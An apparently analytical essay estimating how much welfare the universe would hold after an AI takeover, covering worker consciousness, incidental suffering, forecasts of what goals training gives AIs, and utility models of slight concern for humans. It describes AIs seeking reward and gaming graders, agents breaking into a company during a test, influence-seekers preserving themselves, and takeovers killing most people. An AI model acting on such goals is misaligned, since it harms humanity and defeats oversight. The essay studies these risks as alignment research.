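Competition could raise w whatever the AIs' goals are. If several AIs divide the galaxies and don't trust one another, each has to keep watching the others and planning for war. A commenter on Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) argued that without much coordination, natural selection would favour those who put resources into spreading and eliminate those who used them for bliss. Most minds in such a universe would presumably be workers of some kind.

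### Whether the workers would feel anything

Barnett's argument from octopuses in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is decent evidence about evolved brains but much weaker evidence about an AI's workers, because octopuses have so much else in common with us, including a nervous system and a body to protect.

Functional theories of consciousness apply to machines more directly. Long and colleagues list three features that might be enough for consciousness: a global workspace, which shares information across a system; higher-order representations of the system's own mental states; and an attention schema, a model of what the system is attending to. They see a realistic possibility that one of these features is enough and that some AI systems will have it by about 2035. These features also look useful. A worker that has to combine many kinds of information could use a workspace, and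 one that has to catch its own mistakes could use a model of its own thinking. So if one of these theories is right, p could be high for difficult work.

An AI might find designs for workers without welfare, though. Evolution can only modify brains that already exist, while an AI could rebuild its workers from scratch and would have billions of years to improve them. Bostrom imagined that this might lead to "a Disneyland with no children", a society full of technological marvels but without a single conscious being (quoted in Raemon, 2022).

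An AI that didn't care whether its workers were conscious would use whichever kind did the job on less energy, even if the difference were only 1%. So for any one kind of work, the workers would probably be all conscious or all unconscious, and a p of 20% mostly reflects our uncertainty about which. Soares's credence of around 90% that almost no superintelligent AIs would be conscious is similarly all-or-nothing.

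Human skills suggest that whether a worker is conscious could depend on the kind of work it does. A learner driver has to attend to every gear change, but a practiced driver can change gear while thinking about something else. If consciousness mainly helps with unfamiliar problems, the machines guarding the iron spheres would feel little and the mathematicians might feel a great deal. A civilization with many kinds of work would also need many designs of worker, which makes it more likely that at least some would be conscious.

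Experts disagree about whether people will create conscious machines deliberately or as by-products of other developments. Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad put this question to 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*, and opinions were split. They had told everyone to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

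Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. That bias may not have affected their participants' forecasts of when digital minds will arrive by much. The participants gave a 50% chance of a digital mind by 2050, and a larger survey that Caviola and Saad cited found the same date among both AI researchers and the American public. But these are opinions about a question that nobody knows how to test, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the date is right.

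Shiller forecasts the number of minds by counting systems with certain observable traits. He gets hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, with a 95% confidence interval that would span several orders of magnitude. In his median case, most are virtual friends, personal assistants and game characters. An AI that had killed the people who use these systems would have no use for them. Unlikely scenarios with enormous numbers of minds dominate his expected total, which consists mainly of participants in simulations and replacements for office workers. Their numbers needn't depend on how many humans there are, so they are a better model for the workers of an AI civilization.

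Caviola, Saad and Shiller all forecast systems that people will build, mostly for other people. If one of those systems turned out to be conscious even though its developers had aimed only at performance, that would be a good reason to raise p, because it would show that experience can arise without anyone wanting it, though not that it would persist through a billion years of redesign. Finding that language models feel nothing would be a weaker reason to lower p, since later workers might have a workspace or self-model that those models lack.

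### How good their lives would be

Even if most of the universe's computers ran conscious workers, they might not produce much welfare. Shulman uses "hedonium" for computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for the equivalent for pain. He thinks computers designed for any other task would matter orders of magnitude less to a hedonist. If they mattered 1,000 times less, an AI that ran happy workers on everything it owned would produce only 0.001R.

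*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Shulman and Bostrom, gives several reasons why digital minds could get more welfare than humans from the same resources. One is that they may need less energy to run. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. But the same efficient hardware could run hedonium, so this efficiency doesn't raise d, which measures the workers against the best achievable use.

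Speed doesn't raise d by much either. A digital mind might think thousands or even millions of times faster than a human, and so fit many years of experience into one calendar year. But Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that, up to very high speeds, running a mind twice as fast takes close to twice the hardware, so each unit of hardware supports about as much experience as before.

How much people enjoy food depends on how hungry they are, and boredom and tolerance wear down most other pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the worst pains may also be more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. An engineer could remove these limits. An AI that cared only about output would have a reason to get rid of boredom, which slows workers down, but not to add bliss, which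 might distract them.

To see how low d could be, suppose that 1% of a worker's computing goes into producing feelings. The worker feels pleasure half the time, at 6% of the greatest possible intensity, and displeasure the other half, at 4%. This averages to a net 1% pleasure, so d is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. With that density, the theorem-proving AI in the table would produce 0.000018R instead of 0.0018R. If we swap the 6% and the 4%, d becomes −0.0001, and every worker makes the universe worse even though its feelings are still mild.

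Greenblatt guesses that two agents who both maximize good experiences could differ a hundredfold by each other's standards. This is another reason to expect a low d. If agents trying to create good experiences can fall that far short, it would be surprising if workers whom nobody designed to be happy had a density near 1.

All of this assumes that welfare consists of feelings. If it consists of getting what one wants, the workers could do much better. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an engineer could give a digital mind desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. An AI that wants theorems has a reason to build mathematicians who want theorems too, and for them, being productive would be almost the same as being well off. Some philosophers exclude unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. Wanting to prove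 theorems would presumably still count, though wanting to guard iron spheres might not.

### Suffering nobody intended

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that an AI could cause suffering on a vast scale simply by being indifferent to it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls such cases "incidental", meaning that the suffering is a side effect of pursuing some large-scale goal.

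Sotala and Gloor start from the fact that pain is widespread among animals. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, which suggests that it might be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that needed robots or software agents might therefore build them to feel pain if that were the most efficient way to control their behaviour. Humans evolved empathy because of how they lived together, but a superintelligence that controlled everything might have no comparable reason to care about its workers. Sotala and Gloor conclude that these workers might suffer far more than anyone would in an advanced human civilization, where people would have an interest in helping.

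The step from animals to workers is the weakest part of this argument. Pain is useful to an animal that can't work out what a burn will do. A worker that understood the danger could avoid it without needing pain, and one with a backup copy would lose little from being damaged. Milder states such as fear or stress might still be useful to a clever mind, for instance by keeping its attention on a problem. This would make a slightly negative d more likely than an extremely negative one.

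How many minds would suffer depends on how simple a suffering mind can be. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as some philosophers think, an AI might rarely build minds that suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, almost any large computation might contain suffering, even a calculation of pi. Brian Tomasik, a writer on suffering whom Sotala and Gloor cite, leans towards the second view and gives even simple programs that learn from reward a very small amount of moral weight.

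The survey's participants leaned slightly towards expecting digital minds to have positive welfare, but there was no consensus. Optimists cited deliberate design for well-being and digital minds' ability to modify themselves, while pessimists cited neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. An AI takeover would weaken the reasons for optimism more than the reasons for pessimism. Companies may design contented minds because their customers want them to, but an indifferent AI would have no such customers. It would also have a reason to stop its workers from modifying themselves, since a worker that could make itself happy at will might stop working.

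Shulman expects by default that hedonium would produce as much pleasure per unit of energy as dolorium would produce pain, because whatever makes a feeling intense should take as much energy for pleasure as for pain. This offers little reassurance about workers, which would be neither hedonium nor dolorium. Their suffering could easily outweigh their happiness even if the two extremes matched.

Some of the objections to Shulman apply more strongly to workers than to hedonium. The commenter Gwern pointed out that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that terrible pain is easy to cause while pleasure seems hard to induce. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to damage and that artificial minds needn't copy the connection. This is a good answer if someone is designing the mind for pleasure, but otherwise a state that is easier to reach by accident will occur more often.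 In a reply to Shulman, Knutsson notes that hardware optimized for pain might be cheaper or easier to create even if it were no more efficient to run.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions a more radical possibility, that there are no pleasures beyond being perfectly content. On that view, the best life for a worker would be an undisturbed one, so minds that exist only to do the work could lower total welfare but not raise it.

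How the AI replaces its workers may matter too. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour erasing obsolete minds very often and running newer ones on the same hardware. If death is bad in itself, and not only because it cuts life short, a worker erased after an hour adds far more of that badness per year of life than a human does. An AI could avoid this by updating its existing workers instead of replacing them, but it would need a reason to do so.

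### How little suffering would outweigh the good

Greenblatt expects accidental suffering to be mild compared with the best possible experiences. This is reassuring if the AI also creates a lot of happiness on purpose, but when the deliberate share is close to zero, there is little happiness to outweigh even mild suffering.

Suppose that 20% of the reachable resources are used to run conscious workers and that the deliberate share goes to the best possible lives. The table shows how bad the workers' lives would have to be to cancel out the good ones.

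| Deliberate share | Worker density at which V is zero |
|---|---|
| 1% | −0.05 |
| 0.1% | −0.005 |
| One in a million | −0.000005 |
| The Milky Way only (one in 20 billion) | −0.00000000025 |

The mildly unhappy worker described earlier had a density of −0.0001. If workers like that took up 20% of the resources, they would subtract 0.00002R, so a deliberate share of more than 0.002% would outweigh them. But if the AI set aside only the Milky Way for blissful minds, workers who were mildly unhappy for about a fifth of a second a day, and felt nothing the rest of the time, would still nearly cancel out that bliss.

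This makes it quite plausible that V would be negative after a particular takeover. The expected value could still be positive, because a small chance that the AI deliberately devotes a large share of its resources to good lives can outweigh a large chance of mild misery. If the AI either devotes everything to the best lives or runs those unhappy workers on 20% of its resources, simply adding up welfare gives a positive expected value as long as the chance of the good outcome is above about one in 50,000. For someone who gave suffering a hundred times as much weight as happiness, the workers would subtract about 0.006R, so the chance would have to be above about 0.6%.

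The reader who raised natural selection in the comments on Shulman's post also argued that large amounts of hedonium and dolorium are likely to occur in the same scenarios. If powerful agents want to create happiness, their rivals can extort resources from them by threatening to create misery, but such threats are pointless against an AI that cares only about iron. Another commenter asked whether these threats would be more common than promises to create pleasure. This is a fair question, since the same agents would also give up resources in return for such promises.

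Soares gives less than a 0.5% chance to every class of future better than "Conscious Meh". The chance of bliss could therefore be above or below one in 50,000, so his odds don't determine whether the expected welfare of a takeover is positive or negative.

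## What an AI that took control would want

Whether an AI would deliberately fill galaxies with happy minds depends on the goals training gave it and on how it later interpreted them. Nobody can predict those goals in detail. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AIs may escape human control, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that any single guess will probably be wrong.

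Estimating the deliberate share requires knowing whether the AI's ends include anyone's welfare, but not its exact goal. An AI that wants iron spheres and one that wants paperclips would both have a deliberate share of zero. Some kinds of goal are much more likely than others to include someone's welfare.

In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) sorts goals by how training might produce them. He and two co-authors of the scenario, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, each estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in the behaviour of Agent-3, the scenario's automated AI researcher.

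| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers wrote down | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers meant | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or a high score | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several of these goals at once. The estimates are for Agent-3 in general. For an AI that had seized power, the estimates in the first two rows should be lower, since few developers intend a takeover. The three forecasters' estimates for reward differ by a factor of ten. Their categories don't specify whether the AI would want anyone to be happy, so that has to be worked out for each kind of goal.

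### A high score

Much of modern training works by trial and error, where behaviour that earns a high score from a grader (often another program) becomes more likely. Redwood Research infers that we should expect AIs to have motives that make them behave in ways that get those motives selected. Wanting a high score is an obvious candidate for such a motive because it works on every task, including those where the grader makes mistakes.

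Kokotajlo gives reasons to doubt that an AI would care only about its reward. Human brains also learn from reward, but few people care only about their own reward, and the closest cases he can think of are heroin addicts and committed egoists. Training also has a finite number of steps, and situations in which getting a high score differs from doing the intended task might be too rare to shape the AI much.

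Current systems show some evidence of score-seeking. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 interview, Greenblatt says that AIs now think about graders far more than they did a few years ago, and that this shows in their written reasoning. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current AIs as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly centred on doing well in training and evaluations.

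These AIs were all being tested, so their behaviour reveals little about what they would do once nobody was left to test them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, and notes that a typical reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode. An ordinary episode would end long before a probe reached the nearest star, so an AI that cared only about its current episode would have no use for galaxies. An AI that treated its whole future as one episode might want the galaxies to protect its score, in which case it would fill them with guards and backup copies of the score's record.

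Greenblatt considers whether such an AI would be easy to satisfy. If a company told it to design the next iPhone, it might break into its developer's servers, give itself full marks and stop there. But developers would then secure the servers and train AIs not to do this. He worries that this could select for AIs with larger aims, such as one that really wants better iPhones and would take over the world to make them. That AI might use the galaxies for phone factories instead of guards, which would be no better for anyone's welfare.

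A score-seeking AI would have welfare as a goal only if its score measured welfare. The closest measure developers have is ratings from satisfied users, and a program that submits five-star ratings needs far less energy than a satisfied user does. So the share of the reachable universe that the AI deliberately devoted to minds with welfare would be close to zero, unless a high score felt good to the AI and it wanted ever more of that feeling.

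### A stand-in for its tasks

An AI might instead come to want something that merely correlated with high scores in training. Kokotajlo describes an experiment in which a tiny neural network learned to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right of the maze. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the network went past it towards the top-right corner. Heading for the corner had worked just as well in training as heading for the cheese, and it was apparently easier to learn.

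Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) warn in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that AIs that outperform humans at many critical tasks could learn goals that conflict with human interests if developers train them like today's most capable models. The AIs could also pursue these goals in situations unlike their training.

Kokotajlo suggests that an AI first trained on thousands of video games might want to make any visible score counter go up. He also suggests that an AI that often did well by learning things, gathering resources or escaping from repetitive situations might come to want knowledge, resources or novelty for their own sake. If these AIs controlled galaxies, they would build counters, laboratories and stockpiles. A desire for novelty would make the projects more varied but would not add minds with welfare to them.

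The AI's goals could include welfare if its training tasks involved someone's welfare, but a proxy for the intended goal could still lead to a bad outcome. An AI that learned to value curing patients would need sick people, and might fill a galaxy with them. Its deliberate share would be high, but the welfare density could be low or even negative. An AI that valued grateful messages could pursue that goal without any patients.

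Most training tasks aren't like medicine, though. In the AI 2027 scenario, about 95% of the research effort and experimental computing goes towards making Agent-3 better at tasks such as coding, mathematics, video games and AI research. The written principles about how it should behave are relevant to only a small portion of these tasks. If real training is similar, most stand-ins would have nothing to do with people, and the deliberate share would again be close to zero.

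### Human values with mistakes in them

An AI that took control would be much more likely to devote a large share of the reachable universe to minds with welfare if it ended up with roughly human values. It might want most of what people want, including happy lives, but give some of those things unusual weight or leave some out.

The AI could get such values from what it reads. On one theory that Kokotajlo discusses, learning to predict text teaches a model to imitate many kinds of authors and characters, and later training settles it on one character. He cites a preliminary experiment in which models that had read documents about AIs cheating for reward became more likely to cheat themselves. So models can apparently pick up motives, as well as facts, from text.

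This supports the case for human-like values less than it may seem to. An AI that takes its character from text could end up like a kind doctor, but it could also end up like one of the many murderous computers in science fiction. Kokotajlo also considers it an open question whether the character would survive the trial-and-error training that follows.

Developers also try to instil good values directly, and they may partly succeed. Kokotajlo points out that some principles don't hurt the AI's performance in training. Never threatening to kill a user doesn't make the AI less helpful, so that rule should survive, but refusing to take part in unethical schemes sometimes makes it less helpful, so training may weaken that rule. A wish to create happy beings in distant galaxies would hardly ever come up in training, so whether the AI had it would depend on how it extended the concerns that training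 did reward.

Even if an AI's principles survive training, it may come to interpret them in ways that don't interfere with its work. Kokotajlo imagines a rule that the AI must always act in humanity's best interests. If the AI decided that humanity would benefit from slower progress, it could stop working and complain, but its overseers would probably treat this as a bug and keep training it. Training would favour an interpretation of the rule that let the AI keep working. The AI could end up sincerely committed to humanity's best interests but understand them in a way that permits a takeover.

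A kind AI might also not want to create anyone. Kokotajlo distinguishes goals, which are about consequences, from principles such as honesty, which are about other properties of an action. Kindness can be either. If an AI held kindness only as a principle, it would treat anyone it met well, but it could leave every other galaxy empty.

The three forecasters also think it 80–90% likely that Agent-3 would have one goal in some circumstances and a different goal in others. Kokotajlo compares this to a company that maximizes profit but would turn to disaster relief if a disaster struck nearby and people begged for help. An AI like that might be moved by a person in distress and still build factories in every galaxy it reached, because nobody there would be asking for help.

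The deliberate share can therefore be large only if the AI wants good lives to exist and its mistakes leave intact the part of human values that concerns experience. If both conditions hold, the share could be anything up to nearly one.

### Its own states, or AIs like itself

An AI might care about its own states, for example by wanting ever more of some internal signal. Like the pleasure-seeking AI described earlier, it would then devote nearly all of the reachable universe to minds with welfare if the signal felt good, and none of it if the signal felt like nothing.

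An AI that took control might also want to spread. *Fitness-Seekers* describes "influence-seekers", patterns of thought that aim to keep shaping what the AI does, even if that means giving up reward. Developers could produce them by accident. If developers removed every AI they caught grabbing reward, the remaining AIs might include some that passed up reward to stay in use.

An AI that wanted to persist could come to want more copies of itself. If the copies were conscious, the deliberate share could be close to one, because the AI would want them to exist. But that wouldn't give it a reason to make them happy. An AI that wanted as many copies as possible would make each one as small and resource-efficient as it could, and might leave out whatever made the original conscious. Even if the copies were still conscious, their welfare density could be very low.

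The outcome would be much better if the AI wanted its copies to fare well and cared how they felt. An AI could learn that kind of concern from human writing about families and communities, and apply it to other AIs. The future could then contain a great deal of welfare even if the AI didn't care about humans at all.

### What current models prefer

Language models already express preferences about the wellbeing of people and AIs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the preferences of 23 models using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, then switched the order and asked again. From the answers, they estimated a score for every outcome. Because models sometimes contradict themselves, each score is a normal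 distribution instead of a single number. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ² is the variance of that score, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. If this formula predicts a model's choices well, the model ranks outcomes fairly consistently.

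The scores fit the preferences of larger models better. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A less than 1% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the scores from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the models use something like a ranking when they answer.

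Larger models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. If so, the similarity somewhat supports Barnett's claim that an unaligned AI's preferences would resemble those in human writing, although it doesn't show that later training would preserve those preferences.

To find out how models trade one good against another, the researchers asked about different quantities of things such as lives in various countries, animals of various species and the wellbeing of particular individuals. They fitted a curve for each good:

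U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the quantity, and a and b are constants that differ between goods. Comparing the curves for two goods gives an exchange rate between them. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. The model also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

Mazeika and colleagues find this alarming, and most people probably would. But for someone who counts total welfare, concern for other AIs is partly good news, because an AI that values their wellbeing has a reason to create AIs that fare well. The researchers also found a moderate tendency for models to prefer outcomes in which AIs like themselves multiplied, with correlations above 50% for some models, but they describe this part of the study as preliminary. Neither result shows whether what GPT-4o counts as wellbeing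 involves any feeling.

There are other reasons to be cautious. GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright, so its answer can depend on how it is asked. It isn't clear which answer, if either, would guide what it did with real power. The preferences also seem easy to change. When the researchers trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, even in scenarios it wasn't trained on. Long trial-and-error training on other tasks might change preferences much more.

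The fitted curves are also a poor guide to choices about galaxies. On a logarithmic curve, going from 10 lives to 100 is as valuable as going from 10⁴⁴ to 10⁴⁵. The curves may summarise a model's answers well, but that's little reason to think the model would still value lives this way if it had resources for 10⁴⁵ of them.

### Knowing what kindness is and being kind

To predict human writing, a model has to learn what people mean by kindness, cruelty and a good life, but it doesn't have to care about any of them. Similarly, a historian can know which sacrifices the Aztec religion required without wanting to perform them. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about Agent-3, which would understand its developers' intentions about as well as a person could but might not adopt them.

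It's hard to tell what an AI wants from how it behaves. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that AIs that behave identically in training can later produce radically different outcomes, depending on their motives. Two assistants might comfort a grieving user in the same words, one because it wants her to feel better and the other because it wants a good rating. If each controlled a galaxy, the first might fill it with people who feel well and the second with good ratings.

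Predicting a model's preferences from its internal activity doesn't show what the model ultimately cares about either. A model that cared only about pleasing its graders would still need to track which outcomes they liked, and researchers could easily mistake that information for the model's own preferences.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel tells Greenblatt that models seem to say vaguely pro-social things because training has made them feel they must hold those opinions. Greenblatt shares the concern. He says that if someone asks a model how likely an AI takeover is in the next ten years, it gives an answer it hasn't really thought through. The same is presumably true when someone asks it to choose between a human life and an AI's wellbeing.

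### What the AI would think later

Even a sincere preference might not last, because the AI that took over would probably be far more capable than GPT-4o and could spend millions of years thinking about what to do with the galaxies. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that its account of how training selects motives leaves out reflection, and calls this its most important omission.

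Kokotajlo gives an example of how unpredictable reflection can be. Two friends with similar backgrounds and values take a philosophy class and end up disagreeing strongly about trolleys, utopias and infinite ethics. Either of them might have answered differently after seeing a different film the night before. People's values are stable in familiar situations but can shift in almost any direction in strange ones. Kokotajlo thinks the same may be true of AIs, and controlling billions of galaxies would be a very strange situation for an AI.

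An AI might also refuse to reconsider its values. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. An AI like that might never revise its first view of how to use the galaxies, which would be good for total welfare only if that view was good for welfare to begin with. Some people expect advanced minds to converge on the same moral truths. If those truths favour creating good lives, convergence would raise the share of the universe devoted to minds with welfare, however the AI was trained.

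### What would change the estimate

A rough estimate of the chance that the AI would deliberately devote a large share to minds with welfare multiplies three probabilities: that it cares about welfare at all, that it then wants to create good lives as well as spare existing ones, and that this wish survives reflection. Invented values of 50%, 30% and 30% give 4.5%. The bottom of Greenblatt's range requires about the same chance of a fairly good future, if humans would achieve half of the best possible total. Halving all three values gives about 0.6%, close to the limit that Soares puts on each of his better classes of future. Fairly modest disagreements at each step could therefore account for much of the difference between Greenblatt and Soares.

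The estimate should rise if AIs give up reward to help someone when they believe no grader is watching. It should also rise if concern for welfare survives heavy trial-and-error training, or if models that reflect at length from different starting points keep deciding that they want more good lives, including lives very unlike human ones. Evidence about motives would be especially useful. If researchers could change a model's choices by altering its internal representation of how someone feels, but not its representation of the grader, that would be a good sign that the model cared about the person.

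The estimate should fall if AIs keep thinking about scores in situations with no grader, or if their concern for people disappears outside conversations. *Fitness-Seekers* proposes a more direct check called an honest test. Developers would give an AI real control over its own training inside an isolated system, tell it the truth about the arrangement, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. Doing so would be strong evidence that it wanted reward. Leaving the reward alone would be much weaker evidence of good values, because the AI might not believe the offer, and an influence-seeker would turn it down to stay in use.

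## Whether slight concern would yield a slight share

Training might produce an AI that cares a little about welfare and mostly wants something else, such as telescopes. If 1% of its concern were for welfare, it might devote nothing to welfare, the output of a single star, or 1% of its resources, depending on the form of its preferences.

### Three forms of the same concern

Let s be the share the AI spends on good lives, so that 1 − s goes to telescopes, and let a be the weight it puts on welfare. Suppose its utility is logarithmic, so that doubling the number of good lives is always worth the same to it, however many there already are:

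U = a ln s + (1 − a) ln(1 − s)

U is highest when the gain from moving one more star from telescopes to lives equals the loss. That happens when a/s = (1 − a)/(1 − s), which gives s = a. An AI with a = 1% therefore devotes 1% of its stars to lives, and if it chooses the best possible lives, V is 0.01R. A larger universe adds the same constant to U for every option, so the share doesn't change.

Now suppose its utility is linear, so that the billionth star full of happy people is worth as much to it as the first:

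U = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

With a = 1%, U = 0.99 − 0.98s. Every star devoted to good lives lowers U, so the AI devotes none to them. The share s stays at zero until a reaches one half, then jumps to one.

The linear result assumes that a star yields one unit of welfare for every telescope it could yield instead. If it yields k units for every telescope, the AI spends everything on lives when k × a is greater than 1 − a. For a = 1%, that requires k to be above 99. An AI that valued one telescope as highly as 99 happy lives would still choose the lives if the resources needed for the telescope could support 100 of them.

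Finally, suppose the AI wants one star's worth of happy people to exist and doesn't care whether there are more. If it gives them x stars out of a total of T, its utility is

U = a × min(x, 1) + (1 − a) × (1 − x/T)

The first star adds 0.01 and subtracts 0.99/T, which is negligible when T is 10²². A second star would add nothing, so the AI stops at one.

| Form of the AI's utility, with a = 1% | Stars for good lives out of 10²² | Stars for good lives out of 10²³ |
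|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ |
| Linear, equal productivity | 0 | 0 |
| Concern that one star satisfies | 1 | 1 |

Someone who thought the three forms equally likely would get an expected V of about 0.0033R, practically all of it from the logarithmic case.

A linear AI might still give good lives a large share if its main goal couldn't use everything. An AI that wants iron spheres may have starlight left over after turning all the matter it can into iron, and even a very slight concern for welfare would then determine how it uses that starlight. An AI that wants theorems would have nothing left over, because it could use all the matter and energy it reached to prove more of them.

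### What it costs to spare humans

The debate over slight concern has mostly been about whether an AI would let humans live. Keeping them comfortable would take very little energy. Ten billion people using 10 kilowatts each, roughly what an average American uses now, would need about one four-trillionth of the Sun's output, or less than one part in 10³³ of the starlight within reach.

Keeping people alive would set the AI back mainly by delaying it, because building factories as fast as possible would probably make the Earth uninhabitable. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would slow the expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. By Ord's estimate, a month's delay would shrink the reachable volume by about one part in 60 billion. Greenblatt thinks that even preserving the whole Earth would probably take less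 than a billionth of the AI's resources. Scanning everyone's brain and running the copies on a computer might take a trillionth.

In an earlier exchange with Christiano, Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gave several reasons why an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them: it could burn the biosphere for fuel, it would want the Sun's energy, and it wouldn't want humans to build a second superintelligence that might compete with it. Christiano replied that this would gain the AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would matter more. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on preserving nature or honouring gods they don't believe in.

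Soares had claimed in the essay that getting a very capable AI to care even a tiny bit, after it has reflected, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In his reply to Christiano, he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about "something kinda like humans", but he suspected that it would build an improved imitation instead of keeping the originals. He wasn't confident that humanity would get no future. It might end up on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo or even with its own star. He hadn't thought much about which, because it matters so little compared with the rest of the universe.

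On the total view, Soares is right that giving humans one star out of 10²¹ would matter very little. They would add at most 10⁻²¹R to V, even if their lives were as good as possible. A month's delay would reduce V by far more than that if the AI was going to devote even a millionth of its resources to the best possible lives. Someone who counted only total welfare would then prefer that the AI didn't wait.

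Estimates of how many people would die are therefore of little use for estimating V. Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. Levin, in a 2026 reply, expects about 89% to die. He thinks people would fight back once the oceans started to boil, and that the AI would then either lose or exterminate them, with few outcomes in between. The two forecasts differ by billions of deaths, but neither covers what would happen in other galaxies.

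The survivors could be very well off. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that farm animals suffer because farming them is profitable, whereas a superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to mistreat them. If the AI kept people at all, it could make their lives as good as the small amount of matter it gave them allowed. Humanity would then have a high welfare density but an allocation share of practically zero.

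### A fixed fraction or a fixed price

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a slight percentage of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents eats only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. A billionth of the reachable universe may also be several galaxies, which the AI would have to give up for one planet. The commenter thought that small motivations have no effect without something extra, such as a taste for variety.

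The fruit buyer corresponds to the linear AI with a weight of about 1%. Greenblatt replied that he would call this a slight preference. He uses "slight caring" to mean that someone would give up a billionth or a trillionth of their resources even after learning that they are extremely rich. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't spare anyone, since it would have no reason to favour the beings already using the matter. But he thinks people often care about other things too, and he says that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

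His definition nearly guarantees the conclusion, because it describes an AI that is willing to give up a billionth of its resources. It is still uncertain how many AIs would care in this way. The commenter thought this kind of concern suited humans and minds made up of several competing parts, but not an ordinary AI trained by trial and error. Another commenter thought that a superintelligence that ignored scale like this would be much worse at many other tasks. Greenblatt answered that he doesn't find it obvious that advanced minds would value everything in proportion to its quantity.

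Soares had put a related problem to Christiano. Soares might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings who understood friendship. In the same way, an AI could be willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on humans as they are, but find a similar use for those resources that it liked better. Christiano replied that people who try to help others usually ask them first, and stop if those others would hate the result. That seems true of most people, but an AI could care about human welfare without developing the habit of asking.

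A reader of Greenblatt's post on Redwood's website gave a numerical example. Suppose the AI loses one unit of utility for each living human it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses as it likes. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. The reader concluded that this AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing them. It would certainly give up the Solar System, but it wouldn't slow down for long. If there are 10²¹ stars within reach, Ord's figure implies that each year of delay loses about 200 billion of them, so the AI would be willing to wait about 21 minutes. With 10²³ stars, it would wait about 13 seconds.

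An AI willing to give up a fixed number of stars to spare humanity might kill everyone in a situation where an AI willing to give up a fixed fraction would spare them, even if both would have acted the same way in a much smaller universe.

Greenblatt later estimated about a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to use more than one part in 10 billion of their resources to keep humans alive. In the original post, he also gave perhaps a 30% chance to motivations strong enough that the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources. These figures measure how much the AI would be willing to give up, which can be far more than it actually uses. If sparing humans takes a billionth of its resources, an AI willing to give up a thousandth still uses only a billionth.

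The kind of concern that Greenblatt thinks could save humans is also a poor guide to V. It is respect for beings who already exist, and distant galaxies may contain none. An AI could leave every existing creature alone and still turn the rest of the universe into telescopes. An AI with linear utility that wanted as much happiness as possible might kill everyone on Earth to save time and then produce a V close to R.

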